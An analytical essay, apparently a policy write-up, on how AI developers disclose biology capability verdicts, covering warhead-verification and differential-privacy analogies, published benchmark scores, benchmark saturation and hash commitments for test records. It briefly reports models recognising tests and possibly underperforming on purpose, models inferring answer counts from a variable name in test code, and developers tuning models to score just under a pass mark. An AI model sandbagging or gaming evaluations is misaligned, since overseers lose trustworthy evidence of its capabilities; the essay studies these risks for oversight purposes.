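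Some instruments test the object against a threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. This is the closest parallel to a capability threshold, but Glaser and colleagues note that once the two sides have set the threshold values, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. An AI developer that knows a test's pass mark could similarly tune a model to score just below it. Other instruments compare the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust, perhaps because it came from a randomly chosen deployed weapon.

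With an information barrier, the two sides have to trust the instrument instead of each other. That is also difficult, because a modern chip has millions of components too small for X-rays to resolve, so neither side can rule out a hidden function. Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit with no software from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, only 15 of which handle the raw detector signal. Inspectors see two neutron counts, and the ratio between them was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. Two counts reveal more than a yes-or-no verdict would, so the researchers also put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, which stops inspectors from working out the design from the counts.

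A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes an ideal inspection of an honest host as one that would reveal only whether the object is genuine or a hoax.

Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If each bag held 30 marbles and each bucket 5,210, he finds 5,240 in both. He now knows that the bags held the same number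 of marbles but has practically no idea what that number was. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, Bob would have had a nine-in-ten chance of catching her.

In a warhead inspection, neutron detectors take the place of the buckets. The host gives two detector arrays the same secret random starting pattern, then exposes one to the reference warhead and the other to the object under inspection. Each array's pattern still looks random afterwards, but if the objects match, subtracting one pattern from the other leaves only statistical noise. In the simulations, subtraction revealed that an object was missing 800 grams of plutonium. A later version, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), stresses that nobody needs to hide the sensitive information because the detectors never measure it. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead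 verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the method in a laboratory.

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories were less convinced. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they argue that the analogy with cryptography breaks down quickly. The comparison shows only that the objects are alike, so without a trusted reference they could all be the equivalent of an empty container. A pass reveals essentially nothing, but a fail exposes part of the secret pattern and possibly some of the design. Tiny misalignments could also add up to a leak over many passes. And a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person taking part, whereas states want to convince third parties too.

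Some of this carries over to AI. The two states agree on the measurements and the statistical test in advance, just as a developer should fix its decision rule before testing. Marleau and colleagues particularly valued letting inspectors choose at the last minute which object to measure with which instrument. An outside tester could similarly pick tasks at random from a large pool after the developer hands over the model, so that the developer can't prepare for those tasks specifically.

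Warhead inspectors and their hosts agree on the measuring instrument, including what it measures and what turns the light green, and the inspectors can check that it works. This is the most important part of the arrangement, and it does not carry over to biological capability, where the developer usually settles all this alone and nobody has a reference model known to have crossed the threshold. A one-word answer can settle the matter if both sides accept the instrument, but otherwise it withholds the data they would need to resolve their disagreement.

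The audience is different too. A warhead inspector works for one known government under a treaty, while anyone can read a public verdict.

### Charging only for "above"

Statisticians face a related problem when they answer questions about confidential data, such as medical records. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the answers can depend on any one person's record. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε, where ε is called the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives more protection. The curator of the data adds random noise to the answers, and each answer normally uses up some of the budget.

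The sparse vector technique is a way to save budget when the curator only has to say which of many counts are above a threshold. In the version proposed by Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, the curator takes four steps:

1. Add random noise to the threshold once, and keep the result secret.
2. Add fresh noise to each count.
3. Compare the two, and answer only "above" or "below".
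4. Stop after a fixed number of "above" answers.

However many "below" answers there are, together they add only one fixed amount of privacy loss, which comes from the secret, noisy threshold. One person's record changes each count by at most 1, and moving the threshold by 1 would compensate for that in all the "below" answers at once. The same shift can't also compensate for the change in the "above" answers, so each of those adds its own privacy loss.

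Suppose the curator has 1,000 questions and will stop after five "above" answers. If the threshold adds 0.1 to the privacy loss and each "above" adds another 0.1, the total is 0.6, so one person's record can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most about 1.8. Publishing all 1,000 counts with the same amount of noise would add 0.05 each, or 50 in total, and give practically no protection. According to *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020), the amount of data the curator needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions.

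The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions and found that four did not give the privacy claimed for them. Two of the four had no limit on the number of "above" answers, and another published the noisy count itself. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) later gave a computer-checked proof for a correct version.

Publishing only "above" can also withhold more than privacy requires. *Free Gap Information from the Differentially Private Sparse Vector and Noisy Max* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds on an earlier finding that the curator can publish the gap between the noisy count and the noisy threshold without any further loss of privacy. The curator can't safely publish the noisy count itself because, unlike the gap, it helps readers work out the secret threshold that protects all the "below" answers.

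Although the gap resembles a margin, the result doesn't show that a developer could publish a noisy margin with no further loss of privacy. Differential privacy protects one record among many, while a capability verdict is about a single model. Nor could a developer reasonably add random noise to its verdicts, since some would then be deliberately wrong. But the result is a good reason to work out what needs protecting before deciding what to withhold. A medical database has to protect each person's record, which the gap doesn't endanger. In biology, the information that needs protecting is mainly methods, hazardous answers and ways around safeguards, and a margin reveals none of these.

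The technique also saves budget only when most answers are "below". So far, that has been true of the upper biology thresholds, Critical and CB-2. At High, "above" has become the normal answer for OpenAI's new models, so a curator answering questions about that threshold would soon have to stop answering.

### Why bits do not measure harm

The number of bits in a message is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Forty scores on harmless tests could carry up to 270 bits without teaching anyone a method, while a sentence revealing which of eight approaches to a weapon had worked would carry only 3 bits and could do enormous damage. Macdonald and Kemp allow for this by letting a warhead's owner give each secret property its own weight. A developer could do the same, but it would then be making most of its judgement about hazard when it chose the weights.

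A malicious reader can use a "yes" to choose which model to try, even though the verdict contains no method. If eight similar models are on the market and only one is labelled "crossed", the label carries 3 bits of information about which to choose. If three of the eight have the label, it carries log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 bits, and if all eight have it, it carries none. An attacker could probably make much the same choice from a general ranking of models, since a model strong at science is usually strong at biology.

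The verdict also shows which models have the strongest safeguards. An attacker might do better with a slightly weaker model that has fewer filters, and a "no" could help them find one. A "yes" is more dangerous when anyone can download the model's weights, because an attacker can then remove the safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises developers on what to disclose about biology tests and sorts the details into three tiers. It weighs the benefits of openness against information hazards and "attention hazards", where publicity about possible misuse encourages people to attempt it.

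| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, participants' expertise, accuracy on benchmarks, overall risk level, limitations of the study |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, techniques for improving the model's performance |
| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

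Accuracy on benchmarks and the overall risk level are both in the public tier, so the Forum does not generally treat a score as more hazardous than a verdict. It makes exceptions depending on the results. Reports should not draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models, and if a model has crossed a threshold, the testers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level. Some experts also told the Forum that claiming a model lacks a capability requires more openness than making other claims.

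Together, these exceptions would favour publishing detailed evidence for a "no" and very little for a "yes". That is sensible in some ways, because a model without the ability has fewer dangerous results to describe, and a wrong "no" does more harm than a wrong "yes". But if a developer publishes scores only when the answer is "no", outsiders can treat missing scores as evidence of a "yes". Suppose it withholds scores for 90% of models above the threshold and 5% of those below. Outsiders who thought there was a 10% chance that a model had crossed the threshold should raise that to 67% when no scores appear, even if the developer never announces a verdict.

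One result from SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra was worth keeping secret for a while. With its biological classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous test, although earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio then published both results on 2 December. Versions with the full safeguards blocked every request throughout. The 2.1% figure and the model's 61% score on the virology test are both single percentages, but before the fix the 2.1% could have been much more useful to an attacker because it pointed to a weak layer of protection. Waiting for the fix also fits the Forum's guidance, which allows wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has patched it.

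### How much secrecy a bare verdict adds

The figure of 6.7 bits for a score overstates what readers learn about the model, because part of any score is chance. If every true success rate was equally likely beforehand, a score on the earlier 100-task test gives about 2.7 bits of information on the true rate. A verdict that only compares the score with the threshold gives about 0.9 bits. A developer that publishes only the verdict withholds a little under two bits about the model's ability, most of which concern the margin above or below the threshold.

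An attacker would gain very little from those two bits. Someone who knows that a model is rated High and also that it scored 61% on a virology test can better estimate how often it answers hard questions correctly, but would still have to get past the safeguards to get the answers.

The scores are often public anyway. SecureBio runs a dashboard of many models' results, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model with trust-based access, names eight biology tests. If a developer switched to publishing only verdicts, attackers could still look up outside testers' scores for the same model.

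Scores create one hazard that verdicts don't, because they let a malicious reader rank models that have the same label. If eight models are all labelled High, a table of scores identifies the highest scorer and so gives up to 3 bits of information beyond the label. But the differences are often small, and a gain like Astra's three points on the virology test is unlikely to matter much to an attacker. A breakdown by task would be more dangerous than an overall score because it could show which steps of a process the model can help with, information that an average over many different tasks hides.

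The best argument for more secrecy is that nobody can take back a published number, and its danger may become clear only when someone combines it with other information. This justifies caution with new kinds of test, such as the two pandemic experts' attempts to get dangerous ideas from Astra. A developer that is unsure can withhold a result for now and publish a cryptographic commitment to it, so that outsiders can later check that the record hasn't changed. The argument is much weaker for an overall score on an established test, because developers and testers have already published such scores for many models. Publishing only the verdict there adds almost no protection against misuse, and mainly spares the developer questions about how close the model came to the threshold.

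## Judging how much a verdict leaves out

Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI put at least ten models at its High level in biology: ChatGPT agent, the reasoning version of GPT-5, three models each in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families, and two in GPT-6.2. Anthropic's verdicts for 2026 are nearly as uniform. It treated Mythos 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, and it answered "no" on CB-2 for Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A reader who saw only these labels would conclude that very little happened in those sixteen months.

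The published scores show that a fair amount did happen, though they are hard to compare. The Virology Capabilities Test is the best place to start because OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio have all reported results on it. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which lists the test's 322 questions under another name. Human experts averaged about 22% on the test.

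| Model | Date in 2026 | Biology verdict | Score | Who reported it, and what they did with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | 56% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Treated as High | Below 57.8% | SecureBio, left out |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Treated as High | 55.8% | OpenAI, counted as wrong |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Treated as High | 63.1% | OpenAI, counted as right |
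| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Treated as High | 57.8% | SecureBio, left out |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Treated as High | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Treated as High | 49.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Meets High | About 61% | SecureBio, left out |

GPT-6 Astra has three scores on one test, mainly because it refused some of the questions. OpenAI's two figures imply that it refused about 7% of them. Leaving those questions out raises OpenAI's result from 55.8% to about 60% (55.8 / 92.7). SecureBio got 57.8% by the same method, but on a pre-release version.

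The choice of method affects comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is five points above OpenAI's lower figure for GPT-6 Astra but two points below the higher one. The fairest comparison uses SecureBio's results for both models and gives a rise of about three points. That is not much more than the standard error of a single score on 322 questions, which is 2.7 points, although two models that answer the same questions can be compared somewhat more precisely than this suggests.

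Scores on SecureBio's other tests moved in different directions while the label stayed the same. On World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still. Scores trended upwards on ReproBAIT, where a model has to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% of the published performance across six tasks, and a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusals reached 83%. SecureBio reported between 78% and 107% for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the task. GPT-6 Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could produce workable protein designs within the time and computing limits.

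OpenAI's models got better at long computational projects and somewhat worse at specialist questions while their label stayed the same. The gain probably matters more for a threshold about helping people carry out a project, but someone who read only the labels would not know about either change.

### Versions and settings

A model's name doesn't always identify which version the testers ran. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna and treated both as High again. According to the GPT-6 card, its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI described at launch, so a figure for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could come from the original version or the August one.

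OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, and its safety tests at the lowest, because most use happens there. The scores behind a High verdict therefore come from a more capable setting than most people use.

The label can also pass to a new product without new biology tests. On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, which are agents that run GPT-6 Astra continuously. Each has its own cloud computer and can hand work to other agents. For biology, the appendix on dots repeats that Astra is treated as High and refers readers back to Astra's results. Those results still support the "yes" on High, since extra tools can't make a model less capable. They are weaker support for the "no" on Critical, because a model with more time and tools may do things it could not do in the original tests.

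### The tests for High

OpenAI uses four automated tests for the High level, alongside red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a pass mark that informs the verdict but does not determine it. For three of the tests, the mark is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score someone would get by giving the most common expert answer to each question.

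| Test | Questions | Mark | GPT-6 Astra, refusals wrong | GPT-6 Astra, refusals right | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

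OpenAI explained its verdict on Astra by saying that the model was above the mark on three of the four tests and should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. The count of three depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra refused 16 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, and OpenAI counts these as right to get a conservative upper bound, which is reasonable because the model may know the answers it withholds. If they count as wrong, Astra is above the mark on only two tests. On the 44 questions it answered, Astra was right 86% of the time, which is also above the mark.

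The two smaller models are above the mark on two tests each. GPT-6 Sol fell short on a third test by less than one question in 60. GPT-6 Luna's result on the unpublished protocols is 2.2 points above the mark, with a standard error of nearly 4 points, so it could easily be on either side on that test. The score table does not show how OpenAI counted Sol's and Luna's refusals. If OpenAI counted them as wrong, Sol did better than Astra on two of the four tests, but if it counted them as right, Astra did better on all four.

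OpenAI treats all three as High, consistent with its precautionary approach. But the label covers both a flagship model that is far above the experts in virology and a small model that might have fallen below High under a stricter rule. The verdicts would not help a laboratory or a regulator compare the risks of Astra and Luna.

The marks are uncertain too. OpenAI tested 12 experts on the unpublished protocols, so the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. A slightly different group could have moved the mark by several points, enough to change Luna's result but probably not Astra's.

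### The tests for Critical

A model can reach Critical by helping experts make new threats or by doing the whole job itself. OpenAI suspects that creative ideas and biological design are among the main obstacles. Its four current tests concern design. In each, a model has to predict the results of real experiments, three of which were unpublished.

| What the model predicts | Mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
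|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| How viruses and host cells interact | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

No model reached any of the marks, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not need to be treated as Critical. These tests seem to support that verdict well, but it leaves out large changes in the scores between models. On the human protein, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, Astra closed a third of the gap that GPT-5.6 Sol had left. On viral evolution, Astra scored worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra gave the mutations that occurred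 about a third of the probability that GPT-5.6 Sol gave them, and about one twenty-fourth of what the mark requires.

These results can't be combined into one margin because the tests use different scales. Astra is 0.07 short of the mark on the first test and 0.30 short on the third, and nobody knows what either distance means in terms of weapons. OpenAI admits that setting marks for the three newest tests was difficult. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

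For some tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had trained not to refuse, and the table above gives whichever result was closer to the mark. This is good practice because the helpful-only version was not always stronger. On the human protein, it scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40.

GPT-6 Luna did not take the Critical tests. OpenAI considered them unnecessary because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. That inference is probably safe for a small model, but doing worse on the High tests doesn't guarantee doing worse on the Critical ones. The table shows that GPT-6 Sol did worse than Astra in virology but slightly better on two of the four Critical tests.

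### GPT-6.2 and a slight fall

The GPT-6.2 card has biology tests for High, tests for Critical, and a third group for information only. Mowshowitz found that results fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical ones.

The fall in scores on the High tests is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's change of wording, from treating GPT-6 Astra as High to announcing that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the threshold. Lower scores can't have made OpenAI more confident. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would probably guess, wrongly, that the new models had done better on those tests.

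A small fall in score has several possible causes, including how OpenAI counts refusals. GPT-6 Astra got 86% of the questions it answered right on the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, but scored 90% because OpenAI counted its 16 refusals as right. If an equally able successor answered all 60 questions and also got 86% right, its score would be about four points lower. This is plausible because SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused on one hazardous test, though OpenAI later corrected that behaviour. Chance could also explain a small fall, since a score near 90% on 60 questions has a standard error of about four points.

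Mowshowitz worried that the model might have noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI did find that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. But its scores fell slightly on some tests and rose slightly on others, which is very weak evidence of deliberate underperformance, and Mowshowitz said he was more concerned about the problem in general than about these scores.

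The third group of tests is meant to measure abilities that the others leave out. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, in which a model must invent a new method for a prediction task in computational biology, such as estimating how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades the method's accuracy and novelty separately. Only high scores on both are worrying, because a model could score well on accuracy by applying a standard method, or on novelty with an idea that doesn't work. The task is closer to the creative obstacle that OpenAI named for Critical than any of the four prediction tests are. But OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and a good result on it would not by itself change the verdict.

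### Tests that no longer separate models

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, found that every publicly described biology benchmark they reviewed had saturated quickly, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from RAND, looked at individual tasks instead of total scores. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version,

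chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *P* is the chance of a correct answer, the question provides *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*) units of information about the model's ability. With *a* set to 1, a question that the model gets right half the time provides 0.25 units, and one that it gets right 98% of the time provides about 0.02. About 13 of these easy questions provide as much information as one that matches the model's level.

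Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of hard tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in those hard tasks, which researchers also expect to be the ones relevant to real risks. Total scores can therefore make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose a test has 70 questions that both an older and a newer model answer correctly, and 30 hard ones, of which the older model gets 6 right and the newer one gets 18. The total rises only from 76% to 88%, although the number of hard questions answered correctly has tripled.

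Saturation also makes verdicts less informative, because a test on which every new model is above the mark can't contribute to a "no". OpenAI thinks two of its four High tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Both are among the three on which GPT-6 Astra was above the mark. Without them, the automated evidence for High would be one test on which Astra is far above the mark and one on which it is below. The verdict would probably stay the same, given the precautionary default and the other evidence, but it would be based on much less evidence than "three out of four" suggests.

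One of the two is the test on unpublished protocols, where Astra scored 48% and 63%, far below the maximum. OpenAI may believe that the remaining questions are faulty or ambiguous, in which case the real ceiling is well below 100%, or it may mean that new models now always exceed the experts' mark. The three GPT-6 models scored between 39% and 48% on this test even before any adjustment, so it still seems to separate large models from small ones. It could remain useful for measuring growth within High after it stops helping to decide which models are High.

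A test can also fail because a score of zero doesn't show whether a model is just short of an ability or nowhere near it. OpenAI has retired a Critical test in which the model had to pick the one protein in five that would bind to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, with or without refusals, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and the threshold was 30%. OpenAI also found that some versions of the models had worked out how many of the five proteins were correct, which they weren't supposed to know, from a variable name in the test's software. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these details, since "below the threshold" alone would have hidden both problems.

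### What a report should disclose

Readers can work through these results only because OpenAI published the number of questions, the size of the expert groups and two ways of counting refusals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common standard for this kind of disclosure. The standard covers how a test relates to a threat, how the developer built and scored it, how hard testers worked to elicit the model's best performance, how people did on the same test, and how the results led to the verdict.

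The GPT-6 card is fairly good on most of those points. It explains that a response on the virology test earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, which makes the 22% expert average much easier to understand. It also explains why a harmless experiment might be relevant to a threat, and how the two differ.

The step from results to verdict is the weakest part. Astra was above three marks and Luna above two, and both are High, so readers can't infer a counting rule from the outcomes. For Critical, OpenAI reported that no model reached any of the four marks. It would be useful to know what OpenAI would conclude if a model reached one. By the earlier figures for combining tests, a rule that needs one alarm has very different error rates from a rule that needs all of them. OpenAI could state its rule in a sentence without revealing anything about biology.

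Companies can cite information hazards to justify leaving out such details, and sometimes they are right. Ho and Berg found that methods and results were often very opaque, and thought information hazards were probably not the only reason. The missing details discussed here, such as a counting rule or the treatment of Luna's refusals, would not help an attacker.

### Whether differences within a level matter

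A developer could object that the "High" label is only meant to make the company apply safeguards before release. If Astra and Luna both get adequate safeguards, it doesn't matter that one scored 56% and the other 49%, and publishing small differences may encourage people to read meaning into noise. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, for instance, have the same safeguards that OpenAI built for the GPT-5.6 models of the same names.

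This is a good argument for keeping the label simple. People who only want to know whether a product has the stronger protections lose nothing when OpenAI omits the margin, and a three-point change on the virology test shouldn't affect anyone's decisions.

But OpenAI has not treated all High models alike. When it released GPT-5.6, it described its safeguards as "adapted to each model's capability profile", and it used classifiers to check the two larger models' answers during generation. To judge whether the lighter protection on a smaller model is adequate, outsiders need to know how capable that model is, and they can't learn that from the label.

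Tracking growth within a level also gives warning of the next one. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model is Critical, so preparations have to begin before the verdict changes. To outsiders, that change can look abrupt. In cybersecurity, OpenAI reported on 9 July 2026 that the GPT-5.6 models did not reach Critical, and on 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model did. The public labels had not shown how close OpenAI's models were to Critical. In biology, the results on the four Critical tests give some indication. They currently suggest that OpenAI's models are still some way below the marks and are not approaching them steadily.

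## Keeping the evidence and checking a verdict later

Four kinds of later evidence could show that a biology verdict was wrong: a re-run of the same tests, a better attempt to draw out the model's abilities, a trial with people, or an event in the world.

Re-running a test mostly checks the measurement. When SecureBio examined GPT-6.2 Astra, it ran the Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times on each of four variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. All four scored between about 59% and 62%. On an updated version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts, the first variant again scored about 61%. The score therefore seems reliable, but more re-runs would not show whether a model that scores 61% can help a novice make a weapon.

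Outsiders can re-run only some of the tests. In 2025 Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These were the only tests whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to report their methods in full when they use a public benchmark, and to publish one example question from each benchmark they use, with any hazardous details removed.

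Stronger elicitation can overturn a "no" but not a "yes". The outside reviewers of Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 recommended giving the model a larger token budget or publishing how its score changes with the budget. The model could use up to a million tokens on one design task. That many tokens cost $50 at Fable 5.1's prices, and by the reviewers' figures a research scientist in the field earns at least three times as much in an hour. If the score rose steeply at ten million tokens, the "no" would lose some of its support. But unless the verdict said otherwise, Anthropic could reply that it covered only the budget tested.

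An attack would be the most dramatic evidence, but the lack of one is very weak evidence. In the earlier invented example, attackers make 2 attempts a year, and a model raises the chance that each succeeds from 0.1% to 0.3%. An attempt would then succeed about once every 170 years with the model and once every 500 years without it. The chance of ten years without a successful attack is 94% with the model and 98% without it, which is too small a difference to help much in deciding whether the model is dangerous.

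Evidence of attempted misuse arrives sooner but is hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). One case involved a military institution, and Anthropic did not know whether the institution intended its research for weapons. Such cases show that people with relevant skills try to use the models, but not how much the models helped them.

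"Not crossed" is therefore hard to refute. The clearest refutation would be a weapon made with the model's help, which no tester may try to make. A company that decides by overall judgement also hasn't said which lesser result would change its mind. If a later trial found that the model doubled novices' success at a harmless task, the company could reply that the task was too easy or the increase too small. Nobody could show that the company would have set a different standard before seeing the result.

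"Cannot rule out" is even harder to refute, because it concerns only the evidence the testers had at the time. A later trial that found no uplift wouldn't make it false, and anyone who wanted to challenge it would need the original records.

### Keeping records that can settle an old question

Anthropic has already had to revise one of its verdicts, and it could investigate the problem only because it still had the transcripts. The setting that turned off its bioweapon classifiers for contractors also turned off the logging, Constantin reports. The company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent in the eleven months the classifiers were off, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have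 had both harmless and harmful uses.

Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and rated the risk from its models as very low. In August it changed that rating to low because the February report had not considered the contractors' platforms. This was a verdict on risk, but a capability verdict could also need revision. A developer might learn a year later that a test had a faulty answer key or that a setting had made the model refuse. A developer that had kept only the total scores could not correct them.

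A useful record includes the exact version of the model, the prompts and tools, the model's answers, and the instructions for grading them. It should also include any results that counted against the verdict and the testers' reasons for discounting them.

### Committing to a secret record

A developer may have good reason to keep such a record private, since it could contain hazardous answers. But then outsiders can't tell whether the record an auditor sees in 2028 is the one the developer had in 2026. The developer can solve this by publishing a commitment in 2026, a short code that ties it to one version of the record without revealing the contents.

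The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single digit in the file changes the code completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code.

A developer could make and use a commitment like this:

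1. Write down the threshold and its version, the decision rule, the exact model version, the identifiers of the tests, and the scores.
2. Generate a long random string and add it to the file.
3. Run the file through the hash function and publish the code alongside the verdict, in a dated public archive that the developer can't edit.
4. Store the file, including the random string, without changing it. Even an extra space would change the code.
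5. Later, open the commitment by giving the file to an auditor or the public, who can run the same hash function and compare the codes.

Suppose the developer of the invented Model A commits to its result of 20 successes in 100 and later wishes it had reported 17. A file with the new number would have a different code, so anyone could see that it was not the original.

The random string prevents people from guessing the record. Suppose the file contained only a standard sentence, without the random string, and outsiders knew everything in it except one whole-number score from 0 to 100. An outsider could write out all 101 versions, hash each one, and see which code matches. An ordinary laptop would do this in a fraction of a second. Three unknown scores would give about a million combinations, which would still take only seconds.

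A random 128-bit string has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion every second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. The developer has to use a new string for every record and keep each string secret until opening that record's commitment.

It is better for the developer to publish two commitments, one before testing that fixes the threshold, the list of tests and the decision rule, and one afterwards that fixes the scores. When the developer opens both, outsiders can check that it applied the rule it had written down. They still need some evidence of when testing began, such as an outside tester's record of when it received the model, because the developer could secretly run the tests before making the first commitment.

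If the rule isn't sensitive, the developer can publish it, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this for a laboratory trial with novices. They registered the trial before participants started work, and the plan for the statistics before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. They assigned people to groups using random numbers from a public source run by the US standards agency NIST, and named in advance the times at which they would take those numbers, so anyone can check that the researchers didn't pick the groups themselves. An outside tester could use the same source to prove that it picked its tasks at random.

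### What a commitment leaves unproved

A matching code proves that nobody has altered the record since the developer published the code, but not that the record was true. A developer could write down a false score, publish its code, and reveal the record two years later, and the code would still match. To check for this, someone independent has to watch or repeat some of the tests.

The record might also be incomplete. If five tests pointed to "not crossed" and a sixth pointed to "crossed", the developer could commit to only the first five. A prior commitment to the list of tests would reveal the omission, provided the list was complete.

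A match also does not prove that the developer made only one record. It could prepare one file that supports "crossed" and another that supports "not crossed", publish the codes for both, and later open whichever file suited it. An outside body could prevent this by keeping a numbered register with one entry for each model and stage of testing. The developer would also need to name a date for opening each entry, and readers should count a missing or unopened record against the developer. Otherwise a developer could get credit for a commitment that it never intended to open.

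If the developer commits to each result separately, each with its own random string, it can publish a virology score and show the results that contain hazardous details only to an auditor.

This all takes little effort, and it can protect an honest developer too. If a verdict turns out to be wrong, the developer can show what evidence it had at the time. That could matter in court, because California law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

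### False statements and redactions under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon if the harm could be large enough, so a verdict on a biology threshold would presumably often count as a statement about that risk.

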